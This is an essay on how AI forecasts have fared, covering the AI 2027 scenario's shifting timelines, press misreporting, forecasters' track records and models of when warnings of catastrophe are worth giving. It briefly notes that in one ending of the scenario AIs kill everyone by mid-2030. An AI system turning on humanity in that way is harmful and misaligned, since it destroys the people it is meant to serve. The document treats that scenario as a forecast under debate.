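In November 2025 Kokotajlo agreed on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave his current estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, objected to the scenario's title. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus described Krishnan as "frankly pissed", as if he had been deceived. Marcus himself thought that the United States had built its national policy and much of its economy on the idea that AGI was imminent, and that this idea had never had a sound basis.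 He added that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was".

Marcus had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out. He was right that its details would almost certainly not all come true, which the authors also thought. But a later median doesn't "officially" postpone anything. It meant that Kokotajlo, who had given 2027 about a 40% chance, now gave it less. Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo had come round to thinking that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That overstates their agreement, because Kokotajlo thought the odds were roughly even. Marcus's own claim about Trump's second term has no probability attached and can be checked when the term ends in January 2029.

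Some critics wanted the authors to change the title or even retract the scenario. Mowshowitz called the demand for a retraction absurd, since the authors had labelled the story as their most likely scenario and had only changed their minds about how likely it was. But he thought they should display their current median much more prominently. He also said it was perhaps "politically foolish" of them to share the update at all. That is depressing, because a forecaster who lost confidence in the 2027 date and kept silent would have avoided the dispute.

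It is hard to tell how much trust the authors lost. Marcus didn't trust them to begin with, and Krishnan may not have trusted them much either, since according to Mowshowitz he thinks AGI is about ten years away. A commenter on Mowshowitz's Substack is a better example of someone half-persuaded. This reader respected the team's candour but had noticed that they pushed the date back every time they discussed it, from 2027 to 2028, 2029 and then 2030, and had lost confidence in their ability to predict anything. Another reader replied that a few years' difference didn't change the message.

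The first reader's sequence matches Kokotajlo's medians almost exactly. His median was 2027 in January 2025 and 2030 that November. Ten uneventful months can't by themselves explain a three-year shift. He had changed his mind about how fast AI was progressing, and it was reasonable to ask how much weight the earlier figure had deserved.

### Objections from other safety advocates

Eliezer Yudkowsky disliked the title for a different reason. He wrote that he had seen it as a way to look like a prophet in the short term while sacrificing credibility when 2027 came, and that more cooperative people would be hurt by this. He hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect. Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had asked. Yudkowsky noted this as a possible mistake on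 his part.

The authors had chosen the title with the help of an internal survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his successful 2021 forecast "What 2026 Looks Like", and his second was "Crunchtime 2027". His third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like", and with hindsight he thought that only this one would have been better. (Its proposed web address had 2027 in it anyway.)

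Others defended the title. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and has much longer timelines himself, argued that people who believe AGI is near should say so loudly, partly so that others can correct them when it doesn't arrive. Another commenter doubted that any alternative would have attracted as much attention. That is probably true, but it also makes the title a liability, because the year helped the scenario reach the people whose trust safety advocates most need to keep. One of them was Vice-President JD Vance, who appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview in May 2025.

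### How newspapers compared a mode with a median

In January 2026 several newspapers reported on the December model. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo's team had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. The Irish Examiner's headline, though, could suggest that Kokotajlo controlled the timeline rather than forecast it.

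AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors in the coverage. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with an output of the new model that was closer to a median. This exaggerated the change, because the authors' medians were already later than their mode when AI 2027 came out. The same four papers also attributed the default figures on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the site had calculated them from Lifland's more conservative assumptions. The Guardian, the Mirror and the business magazine Inc implied that the authors were once confident about 2027.

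Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Someone who read that superintelligence had moved from 2027 to 2034 would have thought the forecast had slipped by seven years, but those two dates are not both medians.

Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but in the scenario the AIs kill everyone in mid-2030, and only in one of its two endings. The Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity", but the new forecast gave no date for the end of humanity.

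The authors accepted some of the blame. They hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, so a journalist would have had to search for the numbers to make the right comparison. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default. These steps don't undo the effect of the headlines, which were right about the direction of the change.

### How the authors graded themselves

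A month later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what had happened. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, progress that the scenario expects to take twelve months would take about eighteen.

AI 2027's predictions varied a lot in accuracy. When it was published, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, was 72%. AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The overall grade depends on the averaging method. It was between 58% and 66% when averaged by category, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%, which its authors reported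 but thought less meaningful.

If AI kept to 65% of the scenario's pace, its progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors shifted that to mid-2028 to mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. That is a real miss, but a much smaller one than the 2034 date reported in newspapers suggested.

As more data came in, they raised the grade to about 75% in July 2026 and to 70–90% in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lists failures. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but this had apparently not happened. The leading American companies also had worse security than their fictional counterpart. The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public mind, though the authors suspected they had picked a poor survey to measure it.

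Forecasters who grade their own work deserve some suspicion, and the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out a problem with the 65%. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and by the authors' own estimate that speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. Much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in the real world. One of the team replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. This is useful evidence that people want the products, but it doesn't address the smaller-than-predicted speed-up in research.

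### Back to 2027

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). After an eleven-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues therefore estimate that AI has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). In August, Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

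So a part of the scenario that had been far behind schedule was suddenly ahead of it. AI research may have changed that much in a year, but the estimate depends heavily on METR's assumptions about the difficulty of its tests. When METR tried other assumptions, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If AI accounts for 80% of it in each case, AI's contribution could range from 1.08 times, which would hardly matter, to 2.5 times. The public version of the report also omits the evidence for METR's view that growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues had other reasons for changing their minds, and several simple extrapolations gave them dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but they call METR's report the biggest single source of the change. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

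Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger. The Chinese article's title translates as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune". Ten months earlier, the newspapers had presented a later forecast as a retreat, and now an earlier forecast also looked like a reversal.

The team defends making such forecasts on the grounds that people can check them. AI 2027 says that "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" makes it possible to see years later who was right. The team also uses the results to revise its own forecasts. Kokotajlo writes down a detailed trajectory, waits, measures how fast events are following it, and adjusts the forecast to match. A vague warning that AGI might come soon would have given him nothing to measure. Specific predictions are risky, but they can also build a forecaster's reputation. Much of Kokotajlo's comes from his 2021 forecast, which correctly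 predicted, among other things, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

This is a good defence of the dates inside the scenario, which seem worth the ridicule. It is a weaker defence of putting a year in the title, because AI 2027 could have made all the same predictions, and been graded on them, under the name "What Superintelligence Looks Like".

The November post makes the project much more vulnerable to a failed prediction. Before it, if 2027 had passed without AGI, the authors could have truthfully said that they thought this would probably happen when they published the scenario. They can no longer say that about the Superhuman AI Researcher, because all of them now think it will more likely than not arrive in 2027. They also put the year in a second title, after earlier headlines had shown them how people would read it. If by "likely" they mean 65%,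 they still see about a one-in-three chance of being wrong, even without a deliberate slowdown.

A missed prediction might be hard to detect, since no company is likely to fire all its researchers to test whether AI could replace them. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who thought the authors' timelines too aggressive, told Kokotajlo not to worry much about the title. He argued that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody expects it to remain a normal technology, people won't hold the year against the authors, and that if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. He is probably right about the first case. In the second, the authors would have to explain why they gave up 2027 and then went back to it with a year to go.

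## How have AI forecasts fared so far?

The heads of AI companies have mostly predicted advances too early, usually by months or a few years. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and AI researchers have recently predicted them too late, in one case by almost three decades. Safety advocates have made few predictions of catastrophe by dates that have already passed, and the best-known examples of them "crying wolf" are not very convincing. People judge a group's credibility partly by comparing it with its rivals. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, safety advocates will have gotten a date wrong, but many of their doubters will have made larger mistakes.

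### Predictions that came too early

People have checked Dario Amodei's prediction about code more often than almost any other. In March 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). A picture caption in Fortune (2025) left out the "may".

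He didn't specify whose code he meant. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, charitably took him to mean Anthropic's. About seven months after the prediction, it estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects, though some teams had reached 90%. The prediction looked worse for the industry as a whole. When The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it, Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was writing 20–25% of the code that companies actually put into use.

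In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). If he was right, Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic less than five months late. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction after a year. Its writer had marked the date in his calendar expecting the prediction to look laughable, but concluded that Amodei had only oversimplified.

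The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of progress, though. If engineers wrote as much code as before and this was only 10% of the total, the company would be producing ten times as much code. But Anthropic put the overall speed-up of its research and development at "well short of" twofold, as METR (2026) noted in July. METR suggested that AI might write wordier code than people, or that engineers might be using it for low-stakes programs they would not otherwise have written.

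Amodei's handling of the missed prediction probably did more harm than the miss itself. In autumn 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then conceded when questioned that it applied to many teams but not all. Redwood Research worried that Anthropic would be just as slow to admit it if powerful AI failed to arrive by early 2027. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", a margin longer than the three to six months that some of his forecasts cover.

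Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. Fortune (2025) kept the "may", but VentureBeat (2025) quoted the sentence under a subheading that said agents "will" join the workforce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website covering "the loudest public predictions about AI", marks Altman's prediction as missed. That grade seems harsh, because by the end of 2025 Cherny had an agent writing all his code, so agents had arrived in at least one workplace. Most companies outside the software industry, though, had seen no such change.

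Elon Musk's forecasts are harder to defend. In 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly round-up on LessWrong, grades this as mostly false, while noting that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure", and he has since extended that deadline by a year.

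Critics of AI safety still use Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists because he later became one of the most famous people to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger reports that the number of American radiologists instead grew by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and that the profession still has a shortage. These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they don't quite settle his forecast, which was about how well software would read scans, not how many radiologists hospitals would employ.

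### The alleged false alarms

At an event in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". The investor Sarah Guo said there that people had once considered "everything from trains to electricity" the end of the world.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum checked both claims. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead wires after one killed a telegraph worker in 1889. But the writer found no credible expert who thought trains or electricity would end the world, whereas many leading AI researchers think AI might. To test Roose's claim, the writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had failed, and received none that qualified.

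Fewer than 10,000 people saw that request, and many of them already sympathised with the writer, so it could easily have missed something. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 guess that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky is one of the field's founders, and his guess was wrong, but in 2001 he was hoping to build such an AI, not warning people about it.

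The forum writer did find that safety groups had proposed strict rules for AI systems that turned out to be harmless. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society suggested strict requirements for models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations, because such models might threaten humanity if badly misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold. An official who remembers the proposal may treat it as a failed prediction of disaster, even though it was a precaution.

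The most familiar false alarm concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version at first because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was mostly wrong about GPT-2 itself, though spam and fake articles written by AI did become common later, with better models. OpenAI never suggested that GPT-2 could cause a catastrophe, so citing it as a failed prediction of doom misrepresents what the company said.

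In June 2023, headlines reported that Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, had said AI could kill many people within two years. Clifford did say that the models he expected in two years' time could create threats that killed many people, though not everyone. But he was describing what AI might make possible, and the headlines made it sound as if the deaths were expected by that date. He also said that two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum" of predictions for AI overtaking human intelligence. June 2025 passed without the disaster that newspaper readers had been led to expect.

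Amodei's warning about biological weapons has held up better. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that, without safeguards, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply the missing steps for a large biological attack, enabling many more people to carry one out. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that models might reach a similar level of danger that year, by enabling an unskilled person to do what then took a PhD in virology. Two months later, Anthropic released a model under stricter protections because it couldn't rule this out. During 2025, OpenAI also raised its rating of its models' chemical and biological risk from "medium" to "high". Epoch AI, a research group, thinks GPT-5.2 met OpenAI's standard for "high", which includes giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

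Amodei's warning was partly borne out. The dangerous capability seems to have arrived roughly when he predicted, but no known large attack has followed. The safeguards may have worked, or such an attack may still be hard to carry out for other reasons.

A warning by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, looks more like a false alarm. He wrote that AI capable of causing "a very serious incident", with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as "likely false". Brundage could reply that he predicted the capability, not the incident, but a warning phrased that way is very hard to check.

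### Forecasts that came too late

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

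The table combines some of his results with two sets from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters. The mathematical olympiad figures come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the METR time horizon figures come from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
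|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | It did, in July 2025 |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% chance | It did, in July 2025 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Year in which AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize ones | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Todd, 2025 | Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
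| Todd, 2025 | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Length of task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The worst miss was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize for its solution. In the 2024 survey, the median estimate of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a problem of that kind for about thirty years. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about the equations that describe how fluids flow, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving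 a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

Other experts came closer. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median member of their expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected such rapid progress in mathematics. According to Todd, Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

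*2025 in AI predictions* records an overly optimistic forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The round-up correctly marks this as false, but McLau was off by about nine months, compared with about 28 years for the median researcher.

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure it would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. If a model's score doubles every few months, a rise from 2% to 4% looks small, but three more doublings take it to 32%.

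AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged that they had got the pace "just right" overall. But researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to take years to do things that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did within months. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were too pessimistic about AI but far too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

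Sceptics have done better when describing AI's current limits than when predicting how long those limits would last. Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would solve more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says this was probably true at the time, but that AI is now close to matching those forecasters.

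### Who was wrong, and in which direction

The best test of forecasts by people who worry about AI risk is a survey, analysed by Epoch AI, in which 421 forecasters predicted around the start of 2025 what would happen by the end of that year. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Half expected such AI by 2030.

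| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were much more accurate about AI than Todd's article might suggest, and they didn't exaggerate its progress overall. They underestimated how much money AI companies would make and overestimated how worried the public would be. The second error should trouble safety advocates, because it suggests they may misjudge how other people react to AI. The *AI 2027* team also did fairly well. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo placed 41st out of 413, although events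 in 2025 moved at only about 65% of the pace in his team's scenario.

Company leaders have tended to predict AI advances too early, and superforecasters and researchers too late, with worried forecasters in between. Todd suggests that when a company leader predicts something in six months, it will probably happen in six to eighteen months. That fits Amodei's forecast about Anthropic's code. But Todd's scoring relies heavily on mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI has done especially well. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

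A good record of forecasting the speed of AI progress is also weak evidence that someone is right about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. A sceptic who was badly wrong about AI's progress on the maths olympiad might still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

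Lists of predictions can make almost any group look foolish, depending on who chooses the entries. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its "loudest" predictions and marked only one as correct. It credits Yudkowsky with that one, the olympiad gold medal, though he had given it a chance of at least 16%, against Paul Christiano's 8%. State of AI Report, an annual review that grades every prediction it makes, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Its authors may grade themselves generously, but they can't leave out the failures. They say most of their misses were wrong about timing, not direction.

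The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions selects for failure more openly. In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the archive marks this prediction as falsified. Vinge was more precise later in the same essay, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Todd's selection favours the opposite conclusion because he set out to show that people had underestimated AI and covered 18 months of unusually fast progress.

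Even someone who compiles predictions honestly will tend to collect ones that expected AI to advance too quickly. As *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges, people who make striking claims about the next year or two usually expect a lot from AI, and their names and dates are easy to quote. The estimate of 2054 was a much bigger mistake than most of theirs, but it was the median of more than a thousand anonymous answers, so it doesn't damage any one person's reputation.

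## How much should a missed date lower our trust?

A missed date should lower our trust in a forecaster a little if they gave it a modest probability, and a lot if they were nearly certain. Warnings that usually turn out to be false alarms can still be worth giving if the disaster would be bad enough and people keep listening.

### A single miss

Suppose an observer assigns a 50% chance that a forecaster is well informed and a 50% chance that the sceptics are right. The forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within some period, the sceptics give it 5%, and the period ends without AGI.

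That outcome had a 70% chance if the forecaster was well informed and a 95% chance if the sceptics were right. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence, gives the observer's new level of trust in the forecaster:

(0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.35 ÷ 0.825 ≈ 42%

Trust falls by only eight percentage points because both sides thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive in that period. If the forecaster had given AGI a 90% chance, the forecast chance of a miss would be 0.10 instead of 0.70, and trust would fall to about 10%.

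| Forecaster's stated probability | Trust if the event doesn't happen | Trust if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 30% | 42% | 86% |
| 65% | 27% | 93% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

Cautious forecasters lose little trust after a miss and gain a lot after a hit, but they should expect many more misses than hits. If they give the event a 30% chance and the other side gives it 5%, an observer who trusts both equally would put it at 17.5%. The observer's trust in the forecasters would rise to 86% if the event happened and fall to 42% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 50%, which is where the observer's trust started. So a small loss of trust after a year without the event is normal and doesn't mean anyone made a mistake.

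*AI 2027* calls a Superhuman AI Researcher "likely" in 2027. If that means a 65% chance, the 65% row applies, and a miss would lower this observer's trust from 50% to 27%. A miss on Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, which gave powerful AI by 2027 about a 40% chance, would have lowered it only to 39%.

The result also depends on how much the observer trusted the forecaster beforehand. Someone who trusted the forecaster at 90% should still be at 87% after a missed 30% forecast, so people who keep believing the forecaster aren't necessarily being stubborn. It also depends on the sceptics' forecast. If they had said 25% instead of 5%, the miss would lower trust only from 50% to 48%, because the two forecasts were so close. Many sceptics never give a number, which makes it hard to work out how much a missed date should raise our trust in them.

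A missed date is evidence about how well the forecaster predicts timing. It should lower our trust in a warning about danger only to the extent that the warning depended on the date.

### Several misses in a row

Suppose the forecaster says 30% for each of three successive periods, the sceptics say 5% each time, and nothing happens. The chance of that outcome is 0.7³ ≈ 0.343 if the forecaster is well informed and 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 if the sceptics are right. Trust falls to 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.857) ≈ 29%. It would take about seven such misses to lower trust as much as a single missed forecast of 90%.

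The calculation assumes that the forecaster learned nothing from the first miss. If they can explain that miss and change their method because of it, it should count less against their later forecasts.

Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* is about people who update too much. A boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find nothing and call him an alarmist. Only some of them come the second time, and nobody comes the third time, when the wolf eats them all. If the villagers had started out thinking it equally likely that the boy's 5% was right and that there were no wolves, two warnings without a wolf should have lowered their trust in him only from 50% to 47%.

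A commenter on the parable pointed out that a boy who announces a 5% chance of a wolf differs from one who shouts "wolf!" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%. Villagers would reasonably start to ignore the second boy, as people ignore oversensitive car alarms. Newspapers can easily turn the first kind of warning into the second by leaving out the number.

Patience with a forecast should still run out eventually. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AGI will arrive within ten years, with each year equally likely, and puts the other 10% on it never arriving. After one year without AGI they should still be 89% sure, and after five years 82%. After nine years only a tenth of the original 90% is left, so their confidence should be 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.10) ≈ 47%. For most of the decade they can truthfully say that the lack of AGI has barely changed their mind. But if they are still 90% sure in the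 tenth year, they have either learned something new or moved the ten-year window without saying so.

### When is a false alarm worth it?

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, argues on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet that people should warn about wolves quite a few times for every real attack. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, she reckons that up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one attack. Counting the real attack, the villagers would then have responded 100 times, which is as bad in total as losing the flock.

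Grace also thinks she has responded badly to the accusation of crying wolf. When people asked her whether safety advocates had raised false alarms about some earlier GPT model, she was tempted to assure them that she couldn't recall any. She now thinks that by replying this way she would be accepting the unspoken premise that even one false alarm is shameful. If advocates believe they get only one chance to raise the alarm, they will wait until nobody can deny the danger, and by then it may be too late. She would rather people collect and score forecasters' full records.

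Her example follows from a general rule. Let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, and C the cost of a precaution that prevents it. Without a warning, the expected loss is pL. With a warning that people act on, they pay C whether or not the danger was real. The warning is worth giving when C is less than pL, which means when

p > C/L.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) applied this rule to Aesop's fable. They supposed that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and that a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. C/L is then 60/600, or 10%, so the boy should shout even if he thinks there is a 90% chance of no wolf. The villagers in the fable gave up on him after two or three false alarms, and Roulston and Smith suggest that his mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

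In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price makes a similar point about AI without the algebra. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He complains that well-qualified commentators on AI risk, who should know better, have overlooked this.

But the rule doesn't justify every precaution against a terrible danger, because C varies as well as L. To use invented numbers, if the loss is 100, a testing programme that costs 1 is worth having when the probability of the loss is above 1%, while a halt to AI development that costs 30 needs a probability above 30%. A warning that justifies the testing programme may therefore fall far short of justifying the halt.

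The person giving the warning and the people who have to act on it may also disagree about how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed disaster. A shepherd who could lose a hundred times the cost of a call-out will still want to raise the alarm when his neighbours, who could lose only ten times what they spend, have stopped coming. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent will tolerate far more false alarms than a minister who has to justify the spending.

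### Adding the cost of lost trust

The simple rule leaves out the cry-wolf effect. Suppose that people's willingness to heed later warnings is worth V in total, and that each false alarm destroys a fraction d of it. A warning now costs C plus, if no disaster was coming, another dV. The expected cost of warning is C + (1 − p)dV, while the expected cost of silence is still pL. Warning is cheaper when

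p > (C + dV) ÷ (L + dV).

The table uses C = 1, L = 100 and V = 50. Its last column shows how many false alarms per real disaster would be worth accepting at the threshold.

| Heed lost per false alarm (d) | Warn when p is above | False alarms worth accepting per real disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 28 |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 6 |

The numbers in this illustration don't come from data. Researchers have measured how false alarms affect people's response to other hazards, but nobody knows d for warnings about AI. Still, lost trust can matter much more than the precaution itself. At d = 0.3, the threshold would be 13% even if the precaution were free.

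The formula assumes that people act on the warning, that the precaution prevents the whole loss, and that everyone recognises afterwards that the danger was real. If people mistake the prevented disaster for a false alarm, the threshold at d = 0.3 rises from 13.9% to 16%. The formula also assumes that failing to warn of a real disaster doesn't reduce trust, which is probably wrong. If people would ignore all future warnings after a disaster they weren't warned about, the same threshold falls to 9.7%.

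Another simplification is that V stays the same however many warnings have failed. Someone who had given six false alarms at d = 0.3 would keep only about 12% of the original heed (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12), so a seventh warning might do little good even if it were true.

Roulston and Smith instead assume that fewer people comply with warnings issued at lower probabilities. In their simplest case, all forecast probabilities are equally common and the compliance rate equals the warning threshold, so forecasters who warn at 20% and above get 20% compliance. A lower threshold covers more of the danger, but fewer people act on the warnings. If precautions cost almost nothing, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the simple rule would be to warn at almost any probability. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, used a similar threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

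With a more forgiving public and a C/L of 1%, the best threshold in their model is about 30%, which cuts expected costs by more than half compared with a threshold of 1%. But the savings drop below 5% when the public is very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts are rare, because forecasters then hardly ever reach the threshold. AI catastrophe looks more like this second case, and advocates who wait until they are 60% sure may leave no time to act.

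None of this is a reason to misstate a probability. Roulston and Smith think forecasters should report their honest estimates and let users decide how to act on them. Their higher thresholds are for forecasters who either issue a warning or don't, without giving a probability.

The earlier updating example shows how expensive exaggeration can be. A fall in trust from 50% to 42% destroys about 15% of it, so an observer who follows Bayes' rule has a d of roughly 0.15 after a missed 30% forecast. Now take an advocate who privately believes that the chance of disaster is 20%. If she says so, a miss costs her about 9% of her credibility, which puts the threshold at 5%, and her warning is well worth giving. If she says 90% for effect, a miss costs her 81%. The threshold rises to about 30%, and by her own estimate she should have kept quiet. (She might still come out ahead if the bolder claim persuaded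 many more people to act, which the formula ignores.)

Credibility still matters when the loss is human extinction, because the main reason to want people to heed later warnings about AI is that those warnings might prevent extinction too. V therefore grows along with L. If V is always half of L and d is 0.05, the threshold can't fall below about 2.4%, however large the loss. Under the simple rule, it would fall towards zero as the loss grew.

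### Haven't the prophets of doom always been wrong?

A common objection is that people have often predicted disaster, especially from new technology, and the world is still here. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. In 2024, Scott Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and replied that people had also worried about things that did happen, and had worried too little about others, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. A hand-picked false alarm is almost worthless as evidence, because everyone already knew that at least one past worry had not come true.

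Alexander admitted that people on his own side argue in a similar way. Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander had thought this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible, but it is also just one example of someone being wrong.

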